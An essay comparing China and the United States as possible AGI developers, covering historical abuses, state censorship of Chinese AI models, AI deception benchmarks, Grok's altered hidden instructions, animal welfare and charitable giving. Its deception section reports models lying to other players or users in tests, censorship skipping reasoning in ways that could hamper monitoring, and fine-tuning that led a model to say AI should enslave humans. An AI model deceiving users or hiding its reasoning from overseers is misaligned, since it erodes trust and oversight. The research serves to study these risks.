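People on both sides of this debate appeal to history. China's worst case is the Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, which caused a famine that killed perhaps 30 million people. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and the state took grain based on their figures. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao removed him and the famine got worse.

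Some people judge the famine under Mao less harshly than deliberate cruelty because he wanted China to prosper. Intentions matter for prediction, since a well-meaning government should make fewer mistakes when it knows more. But Mao's officials knew about the hunger and were afraid to tell him. An AGI could count the grain itself, but it could also learn to flatter a leader who punished bad news, and nobody would be able to overrule him. The famine is good evidence of what unchecked power can do with false information, but not of what today's party wants, because the party gave up Mao's economic policies after his death.

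Most of the fall in China's birth rate came before the one-child policy that people often blame for it. The rate fell from about six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the end of the decade, as officials enforced later marriage and smaller families. The one-child policy, which began around 1980 and lasted 35 years, was still coercive. In 1983 alone, China carried out about 20 million sterilisations, many of them forced. The party was willing to control even the most private decisions for the sake of a national plan, but that doesn't show it would want the same control if AGI made the country rich.

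The repression in Xinjiang is the most useful precedent because it is recent, happened under Xi and involved AI. It suggests that the present leadership would use a stronger system against any group it considered a threat. The leadership doesn't treat most citizens this way, so we can't infer from it what ordinary life would be like under a Chinese AGI.

The worst American conduct since 1945 has mostly been abroad. The CIA helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed at least 500,000 people accused of communism, while the United States gave the army money, equipment and lists of names. The Vietnam War killed more than a million people, and violence after the invasion of Iraq killed around 200,000 civilians.

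The United States did these things as a democracy with courts and a free press. This suggests that American institutions protect people who can vote in American elections much more than they protect everyone else, so foreigners have little reason to take comfort from them. The record is weaker evidence of how a president would treat Americans, although slavery and segregation show that elections didn't protect everyone in the United States either.

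China has done less harm abroad than the United States in recent decades and hasn't fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979. It did support the Khmer Rouge, who killed well over a million Cambodians. China has also had far less power to intervene in distant countries, so its restraint may not last if it gains a decisive lead.

The closest precedent for such a lead may be the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. It had just used two of them on Japanese cities, but it didn't attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly. That is some evidence that a democracy can hold an enormous advantage without trying to conquer its rivals. The evidence is weak, though, because the United States had few bombs at first and its people were tired of war. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers overseas protested to be sent home, a pressure that a government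 with an army of machines wouldn't face.

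## Censorship and political values in Chinese models

Chinese law requires companies to build the Communist Party's political limits into their AI models. Some people fear that training models to follow these limits also teaches them to deceive, which would make a Chinese AGI harder to control. Others see the models' answers about Taiwan or the Tiananmen Square massacre as evidence of the goals a Chinese AGI would have.

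### From "core socialist values" to pass marks

The Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Article 4 forbids content that incites separatism or subversion, undermines social stability or harms the nation's image (Pan and Xu, 2026, *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*). By November 2025, 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration that the CAC requires before launch, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

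"Core socialist values" is too vague a phrase to test a model against, so in February 2024 the standards committee TC260 published a technical document that turned it into a list and a set of pass marks. The document names 31 risks. Eight of them, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, count as violations of core socialist values, and the others include discrimination and breaches of privacy. It sets three main tests:

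- **Training data.** People check a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.
- **Answers.** The model answers at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable.
- **Refusals.** The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

A model should answer some questions about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore can't pass the test by making its model refuse all political questions, and has to teach it acceptable answers. A national standard with similar requirements took effect in November 2025.

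### Why a downloaded model can answer differently

Developers can meet these requirements at several stages, and only some of the results stay with a model when someone downloads it.

| Stage | What happens | Does it affect a downloaded copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The model learns from text that censors and state media have already shaped | Yes |
| Fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) | The developer trains the model to refuse or to give approved answers | Yes |
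| Filters on the finished service | Separate software blocks questions or removes answers | No |

Training data can affect a model's political answers even if the developer doesn't intend it. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) reports that an open-weight model gave more positive answers about China's leaders and political institutions after researchers gave it extra training on Chinese state media.

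Some censorship is done by filters outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) found that DeepSeek's online service blocked four politically sensitive topics outright with the error message "Content Exists Risk". Pan and Xu found that Baidu's Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. Running a downloaded model on one's own computer avoids these filters, but it doesn't remove any censorship the model learned in training.

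DeepSeek's R1 learned to censor many questions about China. For *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) gathered questions about China from Reddit, Twitter and a language model. They discarded any that two OpenAI models or Meta's Llama flagged as harmful, and kept about 10,030 that R1 censored. R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but for 97 percent of these questions it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China. It refused to answer the rest.

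To compare topics fairly, Naseh and colleagues then had another model write 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics, and two-thirds of the questions on the Great Leap Forward. They also translated the original questions, and R1 censored nearly all of them in Chinese, 81 percent in Korean and 61 percent in Farsi.

DeepSeek's general-purpose model, V3, censored only about 13 percent of the same questions. This exaggerates the difference between the two models, because the researchers had chosen the questions based on how R1 responded to them. But the result suggests that R1's strictness came from its own later training, not just from the text both models learned from.

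### What the models refuse

In the broadest comparison with American models, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They based the questions on Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages blocked in China and events censored on Chinese social media, and generally asked each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM, an early Zhipu model, 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time.

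DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 percent of the time, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions near it praise Mao.

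The gap between the two groups remained large when Pan and Xu asked the questions in English, and it was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. These results suggest that training on more Chinese text doesn't explain the gap alone. Pan and Xu think regulation is probably an important cause, though their comparison can't prove it, and most of the models date from 2023.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested what triggers refusals in newer models. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and set each one in China, a foreign democracy and an imaginary place. Only the place names and the word for the government changed between versions.

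Four Chinese models, including Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6, refused 86 percent of the requests set in China but only 24 percent of those set abroad. Four American models refused 23 percent of those set in China and none set abroad. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but when asked for the same help with Chinese cities, it directed the user to official channels.

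The Chinese models were especially likely to refuse requests to help people organise. They refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, compared with 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors tolerate many complaints but remove posts that could bring crowds together. The models refused more criticism than we would expect from that research, perhaps because a company risks more by giving a forbidden answer than by refusing unnecessarily.

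Counting only refusals also understates the censorship. In Chinese, 23 percent of the answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, for example by recommending official channels, compared with 2 percent in English.

Comparing Chinese models with American ones is less reliable than comparing responses to two versions of one request. Liu and colleagues found that the gap between Chinese and American models was about 18 points wider for political requests than for other harmful ones. However, about a quarter of the possible ways of dividing the eight models into two groups gave a difference at least that large. This difference disappeared when they left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

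### Party narratives and signs of tightening

CAISI measures how often models repeat misleading claims that the party favours. According to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, Trump's AI Action Plan had called for tests of how closely Chinese models follow state narratives, so CAISI was carrying out a political request. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that CAISI found DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers to sensitive questions as American models did.

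DeepSeek V3.1 matched 5 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in English and 12 percent in Chinese, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking matched about 26 percent in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. The user's language can therefore make more difference than the choice between two Chinese models.

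It isn't clear whether censorship of the models is tightening, but enforcement grew in 2025. From April to July, the CAC ran a campaign against the "abuse" of AI. During the campaign, Baichuan stopped using questionable sources of training data, and the security company 360 got better at blocking politically sensitive content. ChatGLM refused least in Pan and Xu's test. This might be because it came out before the Interim Measures took effect, though its academic origins might also explain it.

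However, CAISI's results show no steady trend. In Chinese, DeepSeek's R1-0528 (May 2025) scored about the same as Kimi K2 Thinking (November), while DeepSeek's V3.1 (August) scored less than half as high. The 86 percent refusal rate that Liu and colleagues found in 2026 is not comparable with Pan and Xu's earlier figures, because the two teams asked models for different things. Detecting a trend would require asking one company's models the same questions year after year.

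### Whether censorship teaches models to lie

Rewarding a model for concealing what it knows about Tiananmen might train a skill that the model could later use to conceal its own goals. Chinese models do seem to know more than they tell users. Liu and colleagues asked them to classify political requests instead of helping with them. The three models that always did so recognised that criticism alone didn't involve organising anyone 95 percent of the time, although Chinese models often refused to help with such criticism.

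Qiu and colleagues found a similar gap within single responses. They gave DeepSeek-R1 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had censored, and compared its written reasoning with its final answers. R1 gave no answer on 12 topics. On another 72, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. This never happened with 20 topics unrelated to Chinese politics. The test is crude, because an answer can discuss a subject in different words, but it suggests that R1 sometimes considered sensitive material and then left it out.

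A model can withhold information without deceiving the user. The June essay compares these refusals to an American model's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. In both cases, the user can see that the model is withholding something. A false answer about Liu Xiaobo is worse, but it is a lie only if the model has learned the truth, which censored training data might have prevented.

The essayist looked for signs that Chinese models were unusually deceptive and found two results that suggested otherwise. In LieCraft, a hidden-role game, Claude 3.7 was the best deceiver, followed by GPT-4o and then Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. In a separate test of open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5 had the lowest deception rate, 14.5 percent, compared with 46.8 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 58.7 percent for its gpt-oss-20b.

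LieCraft doesn't settle the question because it tested how well models deceive, and a more capable model should deceive better whether or not its developer censored it. The models it tested are also old. The test of GLM-5 included only two American models, neither among the strongest, and a different task can produce a different ranking.

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in a game with four players and four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and a player who enters the fourth loses a point. Only one player knows which room is bad. A player alone in a food room gets two points, but sharing the room reduces the reward, so the informed player can gain by sending someone else to the bad room. Nobody tells the informed player to lie. The paper counts silence as deception if that player doesn't use what it knows to help the others.

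Other researchers tested models on work tasks. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) covers software engineering and separates active from passive deception, while *AgentDecept* (2026) tests tool-using agents under pressure. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) compares models' confidence with their deception, and includes a model labelled OSS, presumably one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

| Test | Chinese models | American models |
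|---|---|---|
| Open-weight comparison cited by the essayist | GLM-5: 14.5% | gpt-oss-120b: 46.8%; gpt-oss-20b: 58.7% |
| *Confidently Deceptive* | DeepSeek-R1: 52–64% | OSS: 8–15% |
| *Four Bridges* | GLM-5.2: 78% | GPT-5.6 Terra: 6%; Claude Sonnet 5: 59%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 90%; Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6: 100% |
| *AgentDecept* | GLM 5.3 FlashX: 14.2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 15.0%; Claude Opus 5: 0% |
| *SWE-DeceptionBench*, passive | Kimi K2.6: 99.2% | Claude Opus 4.8: 0%; GPT-5.5: 44.2% |

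The results show no consistent pattern by country. Claude Opus 5 deceived in every run of the game but in none of *AgentDecept*'s clear cases. Small changes to a test can also change deception rates. When Casey and colleagues told all the players that one of them knew the bad room, GLM-5.2's rate fell from 78 to 1 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 90 to zero, while Claude Fable 5's and Grok 4.6's stayed high. *DecepEval* (2026) found that an incentive could reverse the order of models. On long tasks, Grok 4.5 deceived less than Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 without an incentive but more than both with one.

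None of these tests isolates the effect of censorship, because Chinese and American models differ in many other ways. A better experiment would train a copy of one model to censor and then see whether the copy lied more than the original. Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 ordinary examples and 30 censored answers about Taiwan, after which it censored its answers to 95.5 percent of new questions on the topic. They didn't test whether it had become more dishonest.

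As side effects of that training, the model began to censor other political subjects and sometimes skipped its reasoning on science questions. Developers read a model's reasoning to look for signs of misbehaviour, so censorship could make a model harder to monitor even if it didn't make the model better at lying.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) studied direct training in deception. The researchers first checked that a customer-service agent knew what a customer was entitled to, then gave the agent an incentive to deny it. Training aimed at deception made the agent's lies more successful in conversations meant as honest controls, but it didn't make the agent lie more often when it had an incentive. A censored model might likewise become better at lying without lying more often. But censorship training mostly rewards refusals and stock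 answers, which take much less skill than a convincing lie.

Developers can also train models to be more honest. In the game with four rooms, the Chinese model Qwen3.6-27B deceived in 86 percent of runs, and honesty training cut this to 6 percent. A Chinese developer could in principle make a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen but is honest about its own plans.

### American models have owners too

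Most American models lean left on tests of political opinion. David Rozado gave 11 such tests to 24 chat models in 2024, and most of the results were left of centre. Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models from several countries to describe political figures. The descriptions tended to reflect the outlook of the place each model came from, but American models also differed from one another.

Chinese and American models both refuse some questions about political figures. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about other political figures. But Claude and GPT also refused more often when asked in Chinese, and Google's Gemini app had a high refusal rate overall because of its safety filters.

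Chinese state media may be influencing American models too. Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. UC San Diego's *Governments may shape what AI chatbots say by shaping the web* reports that the researchers found similar patterns across 37 countries with varying levels of media control. An American company can therefore pass on a foreign government's propaganda without meaning to.

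The US government has also begun to set political conditions for AI models. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. It describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that makes models less accurate. The order covers only what the government buys, so companies can still sell the public models that don't comply. But a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to adjust all its models. The officials who judge whether a model is neutral also answer to the president.

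An owner can interfere more directly. In February 2025 users discovered that the hidden instructions for xAI's Grok included one to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The company blamed an employee and removed the instruction. In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change. In July Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on subjects like Israel and abortion. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should find out what the company or Musk thought.

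So political control of a model doesn't require a communist party. But people who dislike Grok's politics can use Claude or ChatGPT, and the press was free to report each of these episodes. In mainland China, every public AI service must follow the same political limits, and the regulator also controls what the press can say about them. If one company built AGI far ahead of the others, the American advantage from competition would shrink, because users would have no equally capable alternative.

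### What an answer about Taiwan reveals

A Chinese model that gives the official answer about Taiwan may have learned only that its developer rewards that answer, so the answer is very weak evidence of the model's goals. It is even weaker evidence about a future system trained differently.

The experiments suggest that today's models have mostly learned rules about particular subjects. Kimi K2.6 will help organise a petition in Canada, and Kimi K2 Thinking repeats few party talking points in Spanish, but a model devoted to the party's cause would have good reason to persuade foreigners too. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly R1's output. They became good at mathematics and coding but censored at most 0.3 percent of the questions that R1 had censored. The American company Perplexity trained the censorship out of R1 itself.

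In a more capable system, these rules might affect more than political answers. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. If training in one kind of bad behaviour can spread this far, training a model to mislead people about politics could also affect its behaviour in other areas. The risk is greater if a developer rewards convincing falsehoods than if it rewards plain refusals.

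The models' answers are much better evidence of who can give Chinese developers orders. The government told companies what their models must not say, and several independent groups have found the effect in tests. If Beijing ordered the same companies to make an AGI obey the party's leaders over its users, they would probably try.

China's leaders wouldn't have to use the censored version. A company could switch off the filters and retrain the model for officials, giving them an AGI that would discuss any subject and help with any plan. Ordinary citizens might have one that helped them with almost everything except organising politically.

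## Animal welfare in China and the United States

If one society's values shaped the far future, most of the beings living under them might be animals or digital minds (computer programs that can feel) rather than humans. These beings would have little power over the people in charge, so some writers look at how a society treats animals today for a hint of how it would treat those future beings.

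The utilitarian who fears that moral progress would stop under the Communist Party thinks Western countries are more likely to extend moral concern to animals, despite American factory farming. In another discussion, someone said that nothing the United States had done at home, except perhaps slavery, was as bad as the Great Leap Forward. When a reader asked about factory farming, the first person called this a good point and had the impression that animals fare worse in China, but admitted to knowing little about the subject.

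How a country treats animals may hint at how it would treat digital minds. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) cites psychological research suggesting that people discriminate against other species for much the same reasons as they do against other groups of humans. Concern for one kind of outsider might therefore spread to others. But a person who loves dogs might feel nothing for a computer program. Farmed animals are probably a better guide than pets, because people make money from using them, as they would from using digital minds.

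### What the law protects

China has no general national law against cruelty to animals. Chinese legal scholars drafted one in 2009, but the legislature never passed it. In most of the country, no law specifically protects stray cats from torture. The Wildlife Protection Law forbids mistreating captive wild animals, though its main purpose is to conserve species. In February 2020, the legislature banned eating most land-dwelling wild animals, mainly to prevent disease. Shenzhen then banned eating dogs and cats as well.

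Every American state punishes cruelty to animals, and a 2019 federal law covers extreme acts such as burning or crushing them. But the main federal law on animal welfare excludes animals raised for food. Another federal law requires slaughterhouses to make livestock unconscious before killing them, but the government doesn't apply it to chickens, which make up about 95 percent of the land animals that Americans slaughter. Most state cruelty laws also exempt customary farming practices, such as castrating piglets without pain relief, which could lead to prison if done to a puppy.

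About ten states have gone further and restricted cages for hens. In 2018 nearly 63 percent of California's voters approved a ban on selling eggs, pork and veal from animals kept in very small spaces, even if the farm is in another state. The pork industry challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. Chinese citizens have no similar way to impose a law on an industry that opposes it.

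The 2020 Animal Protection Index, published by the international charity World Animal Protection, graded the animal welfare laws and policies of 50 countries from A to G. The United States got a D and China an E. The ten indicators included whether the law recognises that animals can feel, whether it forbids causing them to suffer, and how well it protects farmed, wild, captive and laboratory animals. The index is several years old, and it measures laws and policies more than how animals are treated, so a country can get a slightly better grade while keeping far more animals in cages.

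### What happens on farms

China slaughtered about 17.3 billion chickens, ducks and other poultry in 2024, along with about 700 million pigs, according to its National Bureau of Statistics. The United States slaughters about 9.5 billion chickens and 130 million pigs a year. Adding other livestock and dividing by population gives these rough figures:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Land animals slaughtered per year | 18 billion | 10 billion |
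| Land animals slaughtered per person | 13 | 29 |
| Share raised intensively | About 70 percent of pigs come from farms that sell at least 500 a year | About 99 percent of farmed animals |

The Sentience Institute, a research group that studies how moral circles grow, estimated the American share. The Chinese figure is only a proxy, because a farm that sells 500 pigs a year is small by American standards and may not be very intensive.

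China may kill more farmed animals per person than the United States once fish are counted. Jotautaitė and colleagues cite an estimate that people kill more than 100 billion farmed fish a year. China produces more than half of the world's farmed fish and shellfish by weight. If its share by number is similar, it kills more than 50 billion fish a year, or at least 35 per person, while the United States farms very few. But these figures count animals where they die rather than where people eat them, and Americans import a lot of farmed fish, some of it from China.

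China's farms are becoming more like American ones. In 2018, only about half of China's pigs came from farms selling at least 500 a year. That year, African swine fever began to kill a large part of the national herd, and big companies replaced many small farms. In Ezhou, one company built two 26-storey buildings designed to produce 1.2 million pigs a year.

The American trend is better for hens. About 40 percent of them now live outside cages, up from little more than 10 percent a decade ago. This change affects some 300 million birds but doesn't help the roughly nine billion chickens raised for meat, which don't live in cages and suffer more from crowding and from growing so fast that their legs can fail.

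The United States does no better than China on farming, and it does worse per person for land animals. But China's lower figure is probably due more to lower incomes than to greater compassion, because Chinese people have more than doubled the meat they eat since 1990 as they have become richer.

A country could also stop killing animals without caring more about them. In *A Survey of Consumer Perceptions of Plant-Based and Clean Meat in the USA, India, and China*, Christopher Bryant and colleagues (2019) asked about 1,000 people in each country how likely they were to buy meat grown from animal cells. About 59 percent of the Chinese participants and 30 percent of the Americans said they were very or extremely likely to. The Chinese government included such meat in an agricultural plan in 2022, while Florida and several other American states have banned its sale. If China replaced its animal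 farms first, animals would benefit whatever the reason, but a change made for cheaper or safer food would give little reason to expect people to treat digital minds well.

### What people say about animals

In *A Survey of Chinese Citizens' Perceptions on Farm Animal Welfare* (Xiaolin You and colleagues, 2014), about two-thirds of 6,006 respondents had never heard of the term "animal welfare." But 65.8 percent at least partly agreed that China should have laws to improve it, and more than half were at least somewhat willing to pay more for products from better-treated animals.

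The wording makes some answers hard to interpret. For example, 72.9 percent said that people should improve conditions for pigs and poultry for the sake of food safety, but someone who cared only about the safety of their own food could agree with this. The Chinese word for "welfare" can also mean the benefits an employer gives its staff, so it can sound odd when applied to animals.

A later survey, *Consumer attitudes towards egg production systems and hen welfare across the world* (Sinclair et al., 2022), put the same questions to about 4,300 egg consumers in 14 countries, including China and the United States. In most of the countries, most participants said it mattered to them that hens didn't suffer. Participants could say this without giving anything up, and people in different countries may use the same scale differently, so small gaps between national averages mean little.

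Americans' survey answers don't fit their behaviour well either. In a 2017 survey by the Sentience Institute, 49 percent of American adults supported a ban on factory farming, and 75 percent said they usually bought products from humanely treated animals. If 99 percent of farmed animals live on factory farms, most of the 75 percent must be mistaken.

Attitudes to pets are changing quickly in China, especially among young people in cities. According to an industry report, Chinese cities had more than 120 million pet dogs and cats in 2024, and about two-thirds of their owners were born after 1990. In a 2016 poll commissioned by animal protection groups, 64 percent of Chinese people aged 16 to 50 wanted a permanent end to the dog meat festival in Yulin. But factory farming spread in the United States even though Americans have kept pets in huge numbers for generations, so concern for pets may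 never lead to better treatment of farm animals.

Concern for animals in China is also much older than the modern term "animal welfare". Many Buddhists avoid meat or buy captive animals to set them free, although the released animals often die or damage their new surroundings. The Confucian philosopher Mencius tells of a king who saw a frightened ox being led to sacrifice and ordered his servants to use a sheep instead. Mencius took the king's pity as a sign that he could become a good ruler, and explained that the king had spared the ox because he had seen it but not the sheep. Factory farms in both countries likewise keep most animals out of the public's sight.

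Chinese people who want to help animals have less freedom to organise than Americans do. Since 2017, foreign charities have had to register with the police and find an official Chinese sponsor. Chinese volunteers run shelters and have stopped lorries taking dogs to slaughter, but a national campaign against a powerful industry could easily alarm officials. American campaigners can sue companies, organise referendums and fund candidates. But several farming states have made it a crime to film secretly inside farms, though courts have struck down some of these laws.

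These freedoms may be the best reason to expect American attitudes to improve faster. They let people who care about animals try to persuade everyone else, even if they haven't yet changed how most farmed animals live.

### How Chinese and American models treat animals

A population's values may not reach its AI, but researchers can test the models directly. AnimalHarmBench, released in 2025, measured how much models' answers might increase the risk of harm to animals. Sentient Futures, the group behind the benchmark, found several flaws in it. The scoring penalised answers that might help someone rescue animals illegally but treated legal intensive farming as neutral, so a model could score well by refusing to answer or deferring to the law.

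The second version, now called ANIMA, uses 26 questions and scores a model's reasoning on 13 criteria, such as whether it considers the animals' interests and whether it suggests ways to reduce harm. A model that refuses to discuss animals now scores poorly (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026, *Alignment midtraining for animals*).

Several other tests include Chinese models. In one, Jotautaitė and colleagues showed 17 models 1,003 statements, such as a person's praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models identified 86 percent of the statements as speciesist (discriminating by species) but classified only 34 percent as morally wrong. The two DeepSeek models performed much like the others.

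The researchers also gave seven models a questionnaire designed for people, with items such as "Humans have the right to use animals however they want to". DeepSeek-R1 gave the least speciesist answers, and six of the seven models scored well below the average for American adults. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs.

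Models' actions can also differ from their stated concern for animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph et al., 2026) tested ten models by having them book trips for customers. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the model could choose a bullfight, a flamenco show or several other activities. Choosing at random would have avoided harm to animals 65 percent of the time, and no model did better than that. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers made the harmful option the closest match to each request, so a human travel agent might have booked the bullfight too.

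In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine AI models drove tractors on a simulated farm. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little extra fuel. All nine avoided nearly every rock, which would have damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls. DeepSeek V3.1, the only Chinese model, ranked somewhere in the middle at avoiding animals.

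*Do LLMs Hold Their Values?* (Luong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would keep defending animals when a user argued back. In each of about 1,088 conversations, the user asked an ordinary question, such as which anti-bark collar to buy, then brought up the animal's welfare, and finally argued against the model's position three times.

A related test, Brazilek and McKenna's *MORU* (2026), covers moral reasoning about humans, aliens and digital minds, but not animals. According to Faunalytics' *CompassionBench*, written by the developers of ANIMA, models rank in nearly the same order on MORU as on ANIMA. This supports the idea that concern for animals and concern for digital minds are correlated, at least in AI models. But a model that is good at writing careful ethical answers would score well on both tests whatever its values.

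| Test | Chinese models | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Jotautaitė and colleagues: speciesism from 1 to 7 (American adults: 3.6) | DeepSeek-R1: 1.8 | Llama 4 Maverick: 3.3 |
| Travel bookings: share that avoided harm | GLM-5.2: 19%; DeepSeek-V4 Flash: 21% | Claude Opus 4.8: 64.7%; GPT-5.5: 19% |
| *HarvestBench*: share of animals killed | DeepSeek V3.1: middle of the range | GPT-5.6 Terra: 0.4%; GPT-4o mini: 98.8% |
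| Luong and colleagues: keeping a position under pressure | DeepSeek V4: lower group | Claude Opus 4.7: first; GPT-5.5: second; Grok 4.3 and Gemini: lower group |
| *MORU*: moral reasoning, out of 100 | DeepSeek-V3.2: 79.1 | GPT-5.2: 84.4; Claude Sonnet 4.5: 67.6 |

The differences among American models are larger than any consistent difference between the two countries. An American model came last or tied for last in several of these tests, and two OpenAI models were at opposite ends of *HarvestBench*. The tests include few Chinese companies, usually only DeepSeek, so they are weak evidence about Chinese AI in general. A small circle of researchers who want AI to care more about animals created most of the tests, and they had to decide which answers count as compassionate.

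The person who writes an AI's instructions could have more influence on how it treats animals than the country it comes from. When the travel company described itself as one that cares about animals, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both improved by around 70 percentage points or more. The *HarvestBench* results in the table come from models that had been told their morality would count towards their score. Without that instruction, every model drove over at least 84 percent of the animals.

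Developers can also change a model's attitudes easily. Sentient Futures reports that a small Llama model went from the worst score on ANIMA to the best after researchers added 3,000 artificial documents about compassion to its training. Faunalytics says Claude Opus went from last place to first between versions 4.5 and 4.6, a change the test's creators attribute to a new line about animals in Anthropic's written principles for the model. A Chinese developer could add a similar line.

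Chinese and American models might still differ in ways that depend on language, which these tests would miss. Luong and colleagues used only English and mostly Western ideas about animal ethics, and statements such as those about pigskin jackets also reflect Western habits. Faunalytics reports that scores fell when questions were in other languages or when an animal's welfare conflicted with a cultural practice. The results are therefore weak evidence of what a Chinese model would tell a Chinese farmer.

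The travel test suggests how such a difference might arise. The models avoided a harmful activity more often when a larger share of public discussion about it concerned the animals' welfare. They usually avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii but almost always booked camel rides in Morocco. The test had only 13 scenarios, so the link could be partly chance. If the link is real, public campaigns for animals influence models trained on what people write, and China's limits on campaigning could leave its models with less writing about animal welfare to learn from.

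## Charitable giving, altruism and attitudes to punishment

In a 2016 comparison of 24 countries, Americans gave the largest share of GDP to charity and Chinese people gave the smallest. The utilitarian who fears that moral progress would stop under the Communist Party mentions this but puts little weight on it, because the two countries' cultures and economies differ so much. Other researchers have compared what people do with lost wallets and how harshly they want to punish wrongdoers. All of this evidence is about ordinary people, so it matters here only if their values could influence an AGI's.

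### What the 0.03 percent leaves out

*Gross Domestic Philanthropy* (2016), a report by the British charity Charities Aid Foundation, put giving at 1.44 percent of GDP in the United States and 0.03 percent in China. The foundation counted money that individuals gave to nonprofit organisations, excluding bequests, religious taxes, and anything from businesses or governments. For China it used national statistics for 2013, which recorded 11.6 billion yuan, or about $1.9 billion. For the United States it used tax returns for 2014 and arrived at $258.5 billion.

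The method slightly overstated giving as a share of China's GDP. The foundation measured GDP in 2005 dollars and then adjusted for American inflation, which put China's GDP at $6.4 trillion. At 2013 exchange rates it was about $9.6 trillion, so the share was closer to 0.02 percent.

Leaving out businesses had a bigger effect in the other direction, because companies make most donations in China. UCLA cites a total of 101.9 billion yuan from all donors in 2014, about 0.16 percent of GDP. The American total that year was about $358 billion, or 2 percent of GDP. With all donors included, the American share was about 13 times the Chinese share, instead of nearly 50 times.

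Chinese giving has grown since then. The China Charity Alliance, a national association of charities, counted about 52 billion yuan in donations from individuals in 2020, or roughly 0.05 percent of GDP. Americans gave about 1.5 percent of GDP that year. American donations reached a record in 2025, although fewer people gave, according to *Wise Giving Wednesday* (2026).

Surveys can capture generosity that charities don't record. The World Giving Index is based on Gallup interviews that asked people whether they had donated money, volunteered or helped a stranger in the past month. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Americans Are the Most Generous People in the World, Study Says* reports that the United States ranked first and China in the bottom three for 2009 to 2018. This gap is harder to explain away than the one in the GDP figures, because people can help a stranger without going through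 a charity. But people in different countries may have different ideas of what counts as help, and the interviews are now old.

The foundation has since changed its measure to the share of income that people give through charities, through religious bodies or directly to someone in need. The change can greatly alter a country's rank. The United Kingdom came fourth of 24 countries in 2016. Civil Society's *UK drops to 75th most generous country in CAF rankings* (2026) reports that it ranks 75th by the new measure, though still fifth for donations to charities alone. Nigeria ranks first, at 2.8 percent of income. The worldwide average is 1 percent, according to the Charities Aid Foundation's *World Giving Report reveals factors that increase generosity to good causes* (2026).

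### Why Americans give more to charity

Lower incomes don't explain much of the gap. India is far poorer than China, but Indians gave 0.37 percent of GDP in the 2016 comparison. The Charities Aid Foundation (2025) found that people in low-income countries gave 1.45 percent of their income, twice the share in rich countries.

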